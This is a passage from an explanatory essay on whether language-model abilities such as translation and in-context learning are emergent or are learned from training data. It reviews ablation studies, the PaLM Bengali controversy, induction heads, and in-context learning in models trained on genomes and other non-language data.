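A single opening is only anecdotal evidence. The absurd move sequences may be further evidence, because the model may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak and predicted more weak moves. Carlini also offers a simpler explanation, that the strange moves made the model lose track of the board.

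### Knowledge in and knowledge out

Chess skill came from chess games, and many scientists would hesitate to call that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues explain the hesitation by distinguishing two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behavior comes from many simple parts following simple rules. Their example is quartz, whose electrical properties arise when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure. Those properties were never a target of "design, learning, or selection". In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system extracts a large amount of structured information from a complicated environment, as evolution does in producing organs.

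Krakauer and colleagues say that language models clearly belong to the knowledge-in kind, because they learn from vast collections of text. Training adjusts each component individually, so there is no obvious structure that arises without it. For such systems, people often use words like "trained" or "evolved" instead of "emergent". Langton's ant is much closer to the quartz, since it has no examples of highways to learn from. Saying that abilities "just appeared" as models grew makes language models sound like the ant, but they are more like an organism that has adapted to its surroundings.

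This doesn't rule out emergent properties in knowledge-in systems. Krakauer and colleagues ask for a description of the system's large-scale behavior that works without the microscopic details, together with an account of the local mechanisms that produce it. Flocking is one of their examples, and its familiarity doesn't matter under this standard, though under the surprise test it may have stopped being emergent once animators got used to it.

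A good score is therefore not enough, so the chess results alone wouldn't qualify. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is a better candidate, because researchers changed the network's predictions by editing it. Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models have emergent properties in roughly the sense that a tornado does, since we can study a tornado without particle physics. But they add that the same is true of a simple network that sorts text by sentiment, so emergence in this sense can't show that language models are special.

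### From the objective to the limits

People also use the training objective to argue that models can't really reason, plan or play chess, because they only predict the next token. Hackaday, for example, said that a language model has no concept of the state of the board or of what a rook is.

Millière and Buckner object to such inferences because a low-level description of a system doesn't show that a higher-level description is false. A piano is a set of hammers that hit strings, and it can still produce harmony. To show that next-token predictors lack some ability, a critic needs evidence that a system of this kind can't have it. We can learn from the objective which outputs score well, but not what happens inside a network that produces them. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, makes a similar point with examples about baseball and baking. The model predicts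 tokens in both, so saying that it predicts tokens can't explain how the two differ.

This is a good objection, but the training objective is still relevant. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a failure at planning comes from next-token training itself, not from the transformer architecture. During training, the model always receives the true text so far, even when the earlier steps of a solution give away the later ones. It can then learn to continue a plan without learning how to choose the first step. This is the kind of evidence Millière and Buckner's objection requires, because it identifies a particular task and explains why this way of training fails on it.

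## Translation when bilingual text is scarce or removed

Researchers have directly tested how training data contributes to models' ability to translate. They have counted the translations in the training text, then removed them and trained new models on the rest, a method called ablation. The work goes back to GPT-2, which learned some French from a dataset that was supposed to be in English.

### French in an English dataset

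Radford and colleagues deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector then found only about 10 MB of French in 40 GB of text, or one part in 4,000. Earlier projects on translation without paired sentences had commonly used about 500 times as much French.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested translation by giving GPT-2 several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new English sentence followed by an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 from French into English.

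BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human translator's version. Suppose the human wrote "the cat is sleeping on the old mat" and the program wrote "the cat is asleep on the old mat". Seven of the program's eight words match, as do five of its seven two-word runs, three of its six three-word runs and one of its five four-word runs. The fourth root of the product of these fractions is 0.5, so the score is 50. BLEU also penalizes translations that are too short, and researchers normally pool the matches over a whole test set. Because one harmless synonym can halve a sentence's score, even good translations usually score far below 100.

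A score of 5 is still very poor, slightly worse than replacing each word separately using an automatically built dictionary. The score of 11.5 for translation into English beat several early systems that had learned without paired sentences, but the best such system at the time scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues attribute the better result into English to GPT-2's strong command of the language. They call the performance "surprising to us", because they had tried to remove the French.

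The filter removed whole pages, though, so French quotations inside English articles remained, including those that the paper prints as demonstrations of translation. Writers who quote French for English readers often add a translation. The 10 MB may therefore have contained far more translation than the same amount of ordinary French.

### What would have to be missing

In a talk on emergent properties, Rogers considers how much a developer would have to remove from the training data before we could say that nobody taught the model French. Rogers asks whether translation would count as untaught if the data had no wordlists, then no translated wordlists, then no parallel texts (texts that appear alongside their translations), and finally no French at all.

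GPT-2 is not an example of a model translating French without having seen French or translated French sentences, since its training data, WebText, contained both. Translation by a model that had seen no French at all would answer the objection that the ability was in the training data, but this is close to impossible, because such a model could only guess at French from related languages. The informative experiments train a model on plenty of French but no translations of it. Removing plain French wordlists matters less, since any French text supplies the words.

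### The Bengali claim

On April 16, 2023, the CBS program *60 Minutes* broadcast a segment about Google. The published version, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, opens with "machines that can teach themselves superhuman skills". The main example was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. Correspondent Scott Pelley said PaLM had "adapted on its own" to Bengali, which he said it wasn't trained to know. Google vice president James Manyika said that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali".

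Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, replied that PaLM had been trained on Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data, according to Google's own paper on PaLM. Out of 780 billion training tokens, that is still about 200 million tokens of Bengali. The linguist Emily Bender also objected to the phrase "all of Bengali", calling the claim disingenuous and asking how anyone could even test it, according to AIwire (2023).

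Google answered that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages but "was not trained to know how to" translate between them. In other words, Google did not intend PaLM to translate, which may well be true. That claim would be harder to make about many newer models, because developers now add translations to the training data on purpose. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes translated documents as a standard additional source of training text for multilingual models.

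Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a stronger claim in 2022, when he presented PaLM at the company's annual conference. He said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". He was claiming that translation between the two languages was *not demonstrated* in the training data, and researchers with access to that data could check this.

### Thirty million translations

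Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, did so about PaLM's whole training set. Two of the three worked at Google. They were looking for what they call incidental bilingualism, bilingual text that got into the data without anyone intending it, and they searched for English paired with 44 other languages:

1. They split the training text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, none of which crossed from one document into another. A program labeled the language of every token, and a piece counted as bilingual if it contained a long enough run of English and a long enough run of another language.
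2. They read 100 of the English–French pieces. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 had related content, such as a paraphrase or summary in the other language. Most of the rest mixed languages in conversation, cited foreign names and titles, or put unrelated texts on the same page. Five were errors.
3. They split the bilingual pieces into sentences and computed an embedding for each one with a network that works across languages. They matched each sentence in the less common language to the closest one in the other, and kept the pair if the two were close enough.

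Only 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, and 0.34% contained a translated sentence. But PaLM's training set is so large that this came to more than 30 million translation pairs. High-resource languages such as French had more than a million each, and all 44 languages had at least thousands. Bengali was one of them, so Pichai was wrong. The true number of translations is probably higher, because the search couldn't find translations shorter than a sentence.

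Briakou and colleagues tested whether the pairs were real translations by training an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French–English ones. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

The pairs also showed how people introduce translations. Many had a label before each sentence, such as "French:", which happens to be the prompt that researchers normally use to test translation. Others used a language code ("FR:"), the language's own name for itself ("Français:") or the word for translation ("Traduction:"). Briakou and colleagues tried these labels on the full PaLM without worked examples. For translation out of English they used chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that compares runs of letters instead of words:

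| Languages | Code labels found | Change in chrF with codes | Own-name labels found | Change in chrF with own names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (such as French) | 506 | +4.0 | 781 | +8.0 |
| Medium-resource (such as Korean) | 62 | −13.4 | 136 | +15.5 |
| Low-resource (such as Bengali) | 0 | −25.6 | 64 | +14.0 |

The changes are relative to English names such as "French:". Language codes helped only where they were common in the data and failed badly where they never appeared, as we would expect if PaLM learned the task from such passages. But frequency doesn't explain everything, since own-name labels were rarest for low-resource languages and still helped a lot. Own-name labels helped mainly by getting PaLM to answer in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five worked examples in the prompt, own names and English names did equally well.

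### Training without the translations

None of this proves that PaLM needed the translations. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller versions, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on about 105 billion tokens each. They first replaced the text containing translations with other bilingual text. Then they replaced all the bilingual text with text in single foreign languages, and finally they replaced that with English. The amount of training stayed the same throughout. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian:

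| Training text | 1 billion, zero-shot | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, zero-shot | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | unclear | 17.3 | unclear |

(The paper's five-example scores for English-only training repeat those for "no bilingual text" in every group of languages, which looks like a copying error.)

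Text containing translations made up only 0.5% of the training data, but removing it cut the smaller model's zero-shot score by more than half. The larger model's score fell by less than a tenth. At first sight, this suggests that larger models depend less on example translations in the training data, which would support the case for emergence.

Briakou and colleagues suggest instead that larger models make better use of weak evidence. Plenty of that evidence remained. Removing the translations increased the amount of other bilingual text by half, and that text can still show which words belong to the same topic. Related languages also share many words and names. The English-only model with 8 billion weights could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, which fits this explanation.

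The filters also made mistakes, so some translations remained. Suppose they missed 5% of the pairs. If a small model needs half of the original pairs to learn to translate and a large one needs 3%, the small model will fail and the large one will translate almost as well as before. The large model would then seem not to need demonstrations, even though it only needed fewer of them. So the experiment shows that a larger model can still learn to translate when most of the translations are removed from its training data, but it can't show that the model could learn without any.

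Briakou and colleagues didn't retrain a model of PaLM's size without the bilingual text, so we don't know how much PaLM itself relied on it. The 8-billion-parameter model was much weaker at translating into English from the low-resource languages, a group that includes Bengali. Even when trained on all the data, it scored only 2.6 zero-shot, while the full PaLM scored 30.9.

### Removing every bilingual document

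A more recent ablation seems to weaken the case for untaught translation. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion weights on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. In one version they removed every document in which they detected both languages, about 2% of the total. This should have removed dictionaries as well as parallel texts, so the test is further up Rogers's ladder than Briakou and colleagues' removal of translated sentences.

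With five examples in the prompt, average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8. They then put back only the parallel documents, which were 14% of what they had removed, and the score recovered to 20.2. These included thesis abstracts in two languages, Airbnb listings and dictionary pages. Putting back documents that mix languages without translating, which were 72% of the removed text, raised the score only to 12.4. (The paper's scores for the six separate directions average slightly higher, at 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but the pattern is the same.)

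The models without bilingual documents failed in two ways. When Shao and colleagues asked for German, the model wrote German only 44% of the time and otherwise mostly returned English. When it did write German, it often kept the main point but lost the details. For example, it left "immediately" out of a sentence about student grants and translated a man's "kids" as "Familie" (family).

Removing bilingual documents harmed other abilities that cross languages much less. On a test with a passage in one language and the question and answer in another, accuracy fell only from 30.4% to 27.5%, and another test showed no drop. Shao and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity across languages and checked whether each sentence's closest match was its translation. At a middle layer, this was true for 93.7% of sentences when the training data included bilingual documents and 92.5% when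 it didn't. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%.

This is the most interesting result for people who believe in emergence. The models seem to have learned which sentences mean the same thing in two languages, although hardly any document showed them together. They lacked the exact vocabulary and the tendency to translate on request, both of which parallel documents demonstrate.

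We can only say that hardly any bilingual text remained, because Shao and colleagues' filter first looked for documents that mixed languages, and it counted a document as monolingual if less than about 1% of it was foreign. A long English article with one translated French phrase could easily get through, and GPT-2 seems to have learned from articles of that kind.

### Down to single words and digits

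In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model* (2024), Fu, Liu and colleagues tried to explain why smaller versions of PaLM could still translate when trained without sentence pairs. They suspected that the models learned from translated words, such as a newspaper's English name followed by its Chinese name in brackets. In the Chinese part of mC4, a large collection of web text, they found nearly 2 million documents with translated words but only 2,462 with translated sentences. Removing only the sentence pairs therefore leaves many translated words in the data.

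They then took a small version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and trained it further on one kind of text at a time. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of randomly chosen web text. They measured quality with COMET, a neural network that scores translations:

| Further training on | Chinese to English | Random text | English to Chinese | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
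| Translated sentences | 61.6 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 63.7 |
| Translated words | 60.8 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Mixed languages, no translation | 59.2 | 58.0 | 69.4 | 69.3 |

Translated words were about as useful as translated sentences, and better for translating into Chinese. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sentences, because nearly all of them came from the English part of the collection and gave the model little practice in writing Chinese. BLOOM could also translate before this training, so the scores show what improves the ability, not what creates it. Fu and colleagues agree with Shao and colleagues that mixing languages helps little by itself. The useful documents put a word or sentence next to its translation.

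Fu and colleagues also removed bilingual text more thoroughly than anyone else discussed here. They deleted every English letter from the Chinese text and every Chinese character from the English text, which ruled out translated wordlists as well as parallel texts. Then they trained a model with 560 million weights from scratch. It couldn't produce readable translations, so they measured how well it predicted correct ones, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 200 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

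Perplexity on Chinese sentences fell from 243 to 180 when the prompt included the English original and five worked examples. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a slight ability to translate, learned without any bilingual text. In the other direction, perplexity on the English sentences rose from 66 to 82, so the Chinese original made them harder to predict.

They think that digits and symbols, which the two languages share, served as anchors. Text around "2008" in one language resembles text around "2008" in the other, and a network that uses the same weights for both can gradually line up the rest. The benefit disappeared when they replaced all digits with number words in each language, and also when they gave each language its own layers.

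Simple copying could also explain the result with digits. A model that copies "2008" from the English sentence will predict the Chinese sentence better without understanding either. So the only model here that we can confidently say saw no translated words barely translated, if it translated at all. It was also very small and far from fully trained. Larger models need less evidence, so a large model might do better on equally clean text.

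### The same sentences, together or apart

Removing bilingual documents also removes whatever else they contained. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, avoided this problem by keeping the text and changing its order. They trained models with 1.1 billion weights on mostly English text, to which they added about 88 million sentence pairs in English and either Indonesian or Chinese. In one version, each sentence stood next to its translation. In the other, they shuffled the English sentences, so that each foreign sentence came with a random English one. Both models read the same sentences. These are the zero-shot BLEU scores:

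| Direction | No pairs added | Pairs scattered | Pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Indonesian | 2.5 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Indonesian to English | 1.5 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| English to Chinese | 0.8 | 1.0 | 12.1 |
| Chinese to English | 1.3 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

Including five examples in the prompt didn't close the gap. With them, the model trained on scattered pairs scored 3.3 when translating into Indonesian, while the model trained on pairs kept together scored 31.8, so recognizing the request wasn't the first model's only problem. Qorib and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

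Of these experiments, the one by Qorib and colleagues gives the best evidence about whether training *rewarded* translation. Being able to translate lowers the loss on an Indonesian sentence only if the English original comes before it. They kept every sentence but arranged the data so that originals no longer came before their translations, and translation into Indonesian and Chinese almost disappeared.

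Translation into English did not vanish, however. In *Translation in the Wild*, the philosopher Balashov (2025) distinguishes "local" learning, when a model learns from a text and its translation close together, from "global" learning, when it connects texts with similar meanings from different parts of the training data. He doubts that local learning can explain how well large models translate, because bilingual passages are rare and often untidy. The 14.7 BLEU from Indonesian into English supports him to some extent, as do Shao and colleagues' results on matching sentences. But Qorib and colleagues found that models were better at translating words that had appeared near their translations, so some of the remaining ability may also come from stray translations in the web text they used.

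Any translation ability that came from global learning is a good candidate for an ability that training didn't directly reward. Using the same weights for both languages may help a model predict each of them, and some ability to translate could be a side effect. In Sober's terms, there would be selection of translation but not selection for it.

A model trained to translate in one direction doesn't always learn the reverse as a side effect. Qorib and colleagues gave one model millions of sentence pairs at the end of its training, all from English to Indonesian. It scored 44.2 when translating into Indonesian but 0.07 when translating into English, where a model given no pairs did better. The late training in one direction may have overwritten what the model had learned earlier, since in another experiment the ability to translate disappeared once the pairs ran out and training continued on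 other text.

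## Where in-context learning comes from

Many of the translation tests put five worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-3's best-known results relied on dozens. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from these examples or only recognizes tasks it already knows. They added that it is also unclear which tasks people learn from scratch.

If the examples in a prompt only help a model recognize a task, a few-shot score measures what the model learned in pretraining. If the model learns the task from them, it has a general ability to learn, and we can ask whether anyone trained it to do that.

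### Prompts with wrong answers

A simple way to find out is to give a model examples with the wrong answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this with six models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They replaced the correct answers in each prompt's 16 examples with randomly chosen ones, so a prompt about film reviews might label an enthusiastic review "negative".

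When the examples in the prompt had random answers, scores usually fell by no more than 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. These prompts still worked much better than prompts without examples. A model that learned the task from the examples should have done badly.

Other changes to the examples did more harm. When Min and colleagues replaced the possible answers with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of prompting. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for most of the models they tested. Listing only questions or only answers worked about as poorly as giving no examples. So the models used the examples for the kind of text to expect, the possible answers and the format, but they could already tell a good review from a bad one.

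Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the relation between questions and answers from the prompt, then models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They accepted that models learn in a looser sense, by adapting to the format and the kind of text.

One of the six models, MetaICL, was a version of GPT-2 that its developers had explicitly trained to use examples in prompts. It lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points when the answers in the examples were random, less than the others. This training had apparently made it rely even less on whether the answers were right.

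There were exceptions to these averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences, and nearly 10 points in classification when every answer in the prompt was wrong. Min and colleagues tested only natural-language tasks, and they expected correct answers to matter more in artificial tasks, where a model has less prior knowledge.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

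Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two explanations. They call it task recognition when a model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows, and task learning when it picks up a new relation between inputs and answers. They tested models from three families on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of prompt:

- Correct answers, which allow both recognition and learning.
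- Random answers, which allow only recognition.
- Correct answers in an arbitrary code, such as 0 for one class and 1 for the other, chosen anew for each prompt. The instructions don't mention the task, so the model has to learn the code from the examples.

With random answers, even the smallest models, with about 350 million weights, did better than chance, but more weights or more examples hardly helped. With coded answers, small models did poorly and large ones kept improving with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the version of OPT with 66 billion weights did as well with the code as with ordinary answers. Pan and colleagues point out that most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, which would have made task learning hard to see.

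A harder test is to give a model examples that contradict what it has already learned. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a paper from Google, reversed every answer in the prompt, so that good reviews were labeled "negative" and bad ones "positive". The researchers still scored the models against the true answers. A model that normally scored 90% would therefore stay at 90% if it ignored the reversal and fall to 10% if it followed the reversal perfectly.

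Small models' accuracy barely changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the examples. Post-training might have taught it to do this, but Google's PaLM, which had only pretraining, fell as low as 31%. Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell below chance. Pretraining was therefore enough to produce the ability, and instruction tuning weakened it.

These results refute the view that examples only help a model recognize a task. But much of the learning is attaching new names to a distinction the model already knows. A model that sorts reviews into "foo" and "bar" still relies on what pretraining taught it about praise and complaint. The Google paper has better evidence of new learning in linear classification, where only large models managed to infer an arbitrary mathematical boundary from the examples.

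Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a large model may handle a new code by relating it to patterns it learned in pretraining, and that this could be "an advanced form of" task recognition. Any text that defines an abbreviation and then uses it gives a model some practice with codes, so it is hard to say where recognizing a very general task ends and learning a new one begins.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, add that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that a model's in-context learning is worse when this competition is stronger.

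### One ability behind many

Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that in-context learning accounts for most of the abilities that researchers had described as emergent. Some writers go further and treat emergent abilities and in-context learning as the same thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, lists "emergent abilities are in-context learning" among the definitions in use and describes it as a tacit consensus in the media.

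Wei and colleagues' catalog contains 137 emergent abilities, by Berti and colleagues' count. If most of them combine in-context learning with knowledge from pretraining, we mainly need to explain in-context learning, not each ability separately. But in-context learning may itself have come from the training text.

### Guessing the kind of document

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model updates probabilities as evidence comes in. In Pan and colleagues' summary of the theory, each training document reflects some underlying concept, and the model learns these concepts during pretraining. It then uses the examples in a prompt as evidence about which concept applies.

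Suppose a model has learned three kinds of document in which a country is followed by a city. Lists of capitals make up 20% of them, lists of largest cities 10%, and travel writing 70%. The probability of each example depends on the kind of document:

| Example | List of capitals | List of largest cities | Travel writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Paris | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Brazil: Brasília | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
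| Canada: Ottawa | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

After each example, we multiply the current probability of each kind of document by the number in the table, then rescale the three results so they add up to 1. For the first example, the products are 0.18, 0.09 and 0.21. Dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives about 38%, 19% and 44%.

Now suppose the prompt ends with "Turkey:". Ankara, the capital, follows with a probability of 0.9 in a list of capitals, 0.01 in a list of largest cities and 0.1 in travel writing. The model's prediction is the average of these, weighted by how likely each kind of document is:

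| Examples so far | List of capitals | List of largest cities | Travel writing | Probability of "Ankara" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| Paris | 38% | 19% | 44% | 38% |
| Paris, Brasília | 88% | 0.5% | 11% | 80% |
| Paris, Brasília, Ottawa | 99% | under 0.1% | 1% | 89% |

The model's score on capitals would rise steeply with the number of examples, although it learned nothing new about Turkey and its weights never changed. Paris barely indicates that the task is to name capitals, because it is also the largest city in France. Brasília is almost conclusive, because it is Brazil's capital but not its largest city.

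The theory also explains Min and colleagues' main result. A list of film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" looks like sentiment classification even when half of the labels are wrong, so the model can apply what it learned about sentiment in training.

The recognition theory has more trouble explaining new tasks. If a kind of document has a prior probability of zero, multiplying by the evidence still gives zero, so no number of examples can raise it. A defender can add broader kinds of document, such as "texts that use some consistent code", and the theory will then cover Pan and colleagues' arbitrary labels. But with enough broad categories, the theory can explain almost any result, and "recognition" comes to include most of what people mean by learning.

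In 2023, Raventós and colleagues found a limit to the narrow version. They trained small transformers on linear regression problems, in which the model has to infer a numerical rule from examples. Models trained on only a few rules behaved as if no others existed, as the Bayesian account predicts for a model that considers only the tasks in its training data. With enough different rules in training, the models could also solve problems with rules they had never seen. What a model can learn from a prompt may therefore depend on how varied its training tasks were.

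### Looking back for the last occurrence

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes but doesn't explain how a network does it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed a mechanism involving attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let it use earlier tokens. At each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to each earlier position and brings information forward according to those weights. Olsson and colleagues found that some heads, called induction heads, complete repeated sequences.

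Suppose the word "attention" is split into the tokens "atten" and "tion", and it appears twice in a text. An induction head works together with another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head looks from each token to the one before it. At the first "tion", it stores the information that the previous token was "atten".
2. Later in the text, "atten" appears again, and the model has to predict what follows.
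3. The induction head searches for a position where the stored previous token matches the current one. It finds the first "tion".
4. It copies "tion" forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to "tion" as the next token.

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including two that never occurred together in training, so the model can continue an invented name as easily as a common word.

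Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether such heads cause the ability. They used Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved throughout training, and compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In their copying test, a model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. The ability appeared suddenly, at different times in different runs. All ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never learned to do it.

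In one of the runs, two heads developed the patterns described above as the ability appeared. Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads from just after a jump and inserted them into the version of the model saved just before the jump. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the attention patterns caused the jump. They tested only elementary skills in small models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 tasks in models with up to 13 billion weights and found that copying was the first skill to appear.

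We should expect models to learn this early, because ordinary text repeats itself. Suppose that one token in 50 completes an unusual name or phrase that appeared earlier in the document. A model that gives such tokens a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on them, while one that looks back and gives them 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. Looking back therefore reduces the average loss over all tokens by 0.09, about 2,000 times the reduction from translation in the earlier example with two imaginary models.

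Copying is still much simpler than few-shot learning. After "cat = chat, dog = chien", an induction head can complete a second "cat =" by copying "chat", but it has no earlier answer to copy for "horse =". A head that also matches similar tokens might help with the format, but the model also needs to find the rule that connects the examples.

### What the text has to contain

If repetition in text teaches a model to copy, some other feature of text may teach it to use examples. Chan and colleagues identified three features of training data in 2022 that encourage in-context learning, which Pan and colleagues list and say are all present in natural language:

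- **Clustering:** an item that is rare overall appears many times in the same place. A novel repeats its characters' names on every page, though most other books never mention them.
- **Many rare items:** there are too many uncommon names and words for a model to see each of them often.
- **Changing labels:** the same item goes with different labels in different contexts, as when "bank" means a company in one text and the side of a river in another.

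All three make the surrounding text more useful than memory. For example, when a story introduces a new character, the model has no stored information about that character and has to use the text from earlier pages.

*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) tested a feature closer to few-shot prompts. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar pattern, such as "Lisbon, the capital of Portugal" and, two sentences later, "Madrid, the capital of Spain". The first phrase helps a reader predict the second, much as a worked example helps with a new question. When the researchers removed such structures from real pretraining data, in-context learning became significantly worse. Parallel structures mattered more than exact repetitions of phrases or connections between distant parts of a text.

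This is the best evidence that ordinary text teaches in-context learning by demonstration. The method resembles the ablations that removed translations, but it removes something far more common. The experiments covered only models with up to 1.5 billion weights, mostly on simple tasks, and did not include training from scratch. But if the finding holds for larger models, a web page that lists films and their directors is already a small few-shot prompt, even though its author only meant to write about films.

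Training on artificial examples can produce a much narrower ability. A model trained by Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) learned to infer straight lines and cosine waves from examples but failed on functions that combined the two. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) cites this result to distinguish what models learn when trained explicitly on sequences of examples from the ability of language models to use examples for a far wider range of tasks, and treats the two as separate phenomena. But the difference could also come from the variety of the data, since web text contains many more kinds of pattern than two families of functions. Raventós and colleagues' results support this simpler explanation.

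### Genomes, proteins and chess games

Most research on in-context learning uses human text, so it is hard to tell whether in-context learning requires language. Breslow and colleagues therefore tested Evo2, a family of models that predict the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of DNA. The largest has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens.

They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for instance by reversing it, flipping every bit or moving the first bit to the end. They then replaced the ones and zeros with randomly chosen nucleotides. If A stands for 1 and C for 0, the rule that moves the first bit to the end turns ACAACACA into CAACACAA. The model received a series of such pairs and had to complete a new one. The researchers gave the same tasks to Qwen3, a family of language models, using random digits instead of nucleotides.

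With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% of the answers exactly right, and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35%. More examples helped both families, but didn't help a simple program that always guessed the most common answer in the prompt. Evo2 was much better at copying a string unchanged (62.5% compared with 12.5%), but each figure comes from only eight trials, and Qwen3 could copy easily when the prompt used a familiar layout with arrows and line breaks. Breslow and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that Evo2 can learn in context, but don't claim that it does so better than language models.

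In a follow-up, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, tested models of six kinds of data, with 128 trials for every rule. They also shuffled the answers among the examples, as a stricter control. A model that only learns what answers look like should do equally well with correct and shuffled pairs. These are the results with the largest number of examples they tried for each model, between 31 and 64:

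| Training data | Correct pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| Genomes | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| Proteins | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| Integer sequences | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Images | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| Measurements over time | 32.6% | 14.0% |

The scores with shuffled pairs are well above zero partly because some rules always give the same output. For rules with only two possible outputs, shuffling can teach the model the opposite rule, which makes the gap somewhat larger than it should be.

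All six models benefited from correct pairs, but their training data isn't equally good evidence. The integer sequences came from an encyclopedia of sequences that mostly follow mathematical rules, so they closely resemble the test, as Breslow and colleagues acknowledge. The model of measurements over time had trained partly on artificial data. Genomes and proteins are better evidence because no person wrote them, so they can't contain examples written to explain a task.

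Genomes are full of repeated sequences and recurring motifs, though, so a model can often predict the next nucleotide better by finding a similar stretch earlier in the sequence. The 2025 paper concludes that explanations based only on human language must be incomplete, but it allows that DNA and language may share the statistical properties that produce in-context learning. That would fit Chan and colleagues' account, which doesn't mention words or grammar.

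Structure alone wasn't enough in two other cases. A model trained on chess games did no better with correct pairs than with shuffled ones, and a model trained on piano music gained only about one percentage point. Both models were small, with about 50 million weights, and the chess model received at most eight examples in a simplified version of the test. Breslow and colleagues also caution that a better prompt might reveal an ability they missed. But the results are some evidence against the idea that in-context learning appears whenever a network learns to predict complicated sequences.

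### Practice on patterns without meaning

Other researchers have trained models on artificial data before training them on language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) started with 164 million tokens from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step, with each cell's next state depending on its neighbors. They then trained the models on ordinary text. These models reached the same loss on text up to 1.6 times faster than models that skipped the first stage. Starting with automata data also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of high-quality text.

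Baherwani and colleagues used the same kind of data to study in-context learning. They trained models with 160 million weights, first on automata or artificial sequences of matching brackets, and then on 10 billion tokens of web text. With either kind of initial training, models learned to complete a repeated word earlier than models trained on web text alone, even counting the extra tokens. The initial training didn't consistently help models learn to continue a numbered list sooner. Baherwani and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they had only four runs of each kind and the results varied widely between runs.

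Artificial sequences can directly reward the use of context, so we shouldn't conclude that the ability came from nowhere. In another experiment in the same paper, each sequence followed one of up to 256 rules. The data contained no words, but to predict it, the model had to infer which rule applied, using the earlier states as examples.

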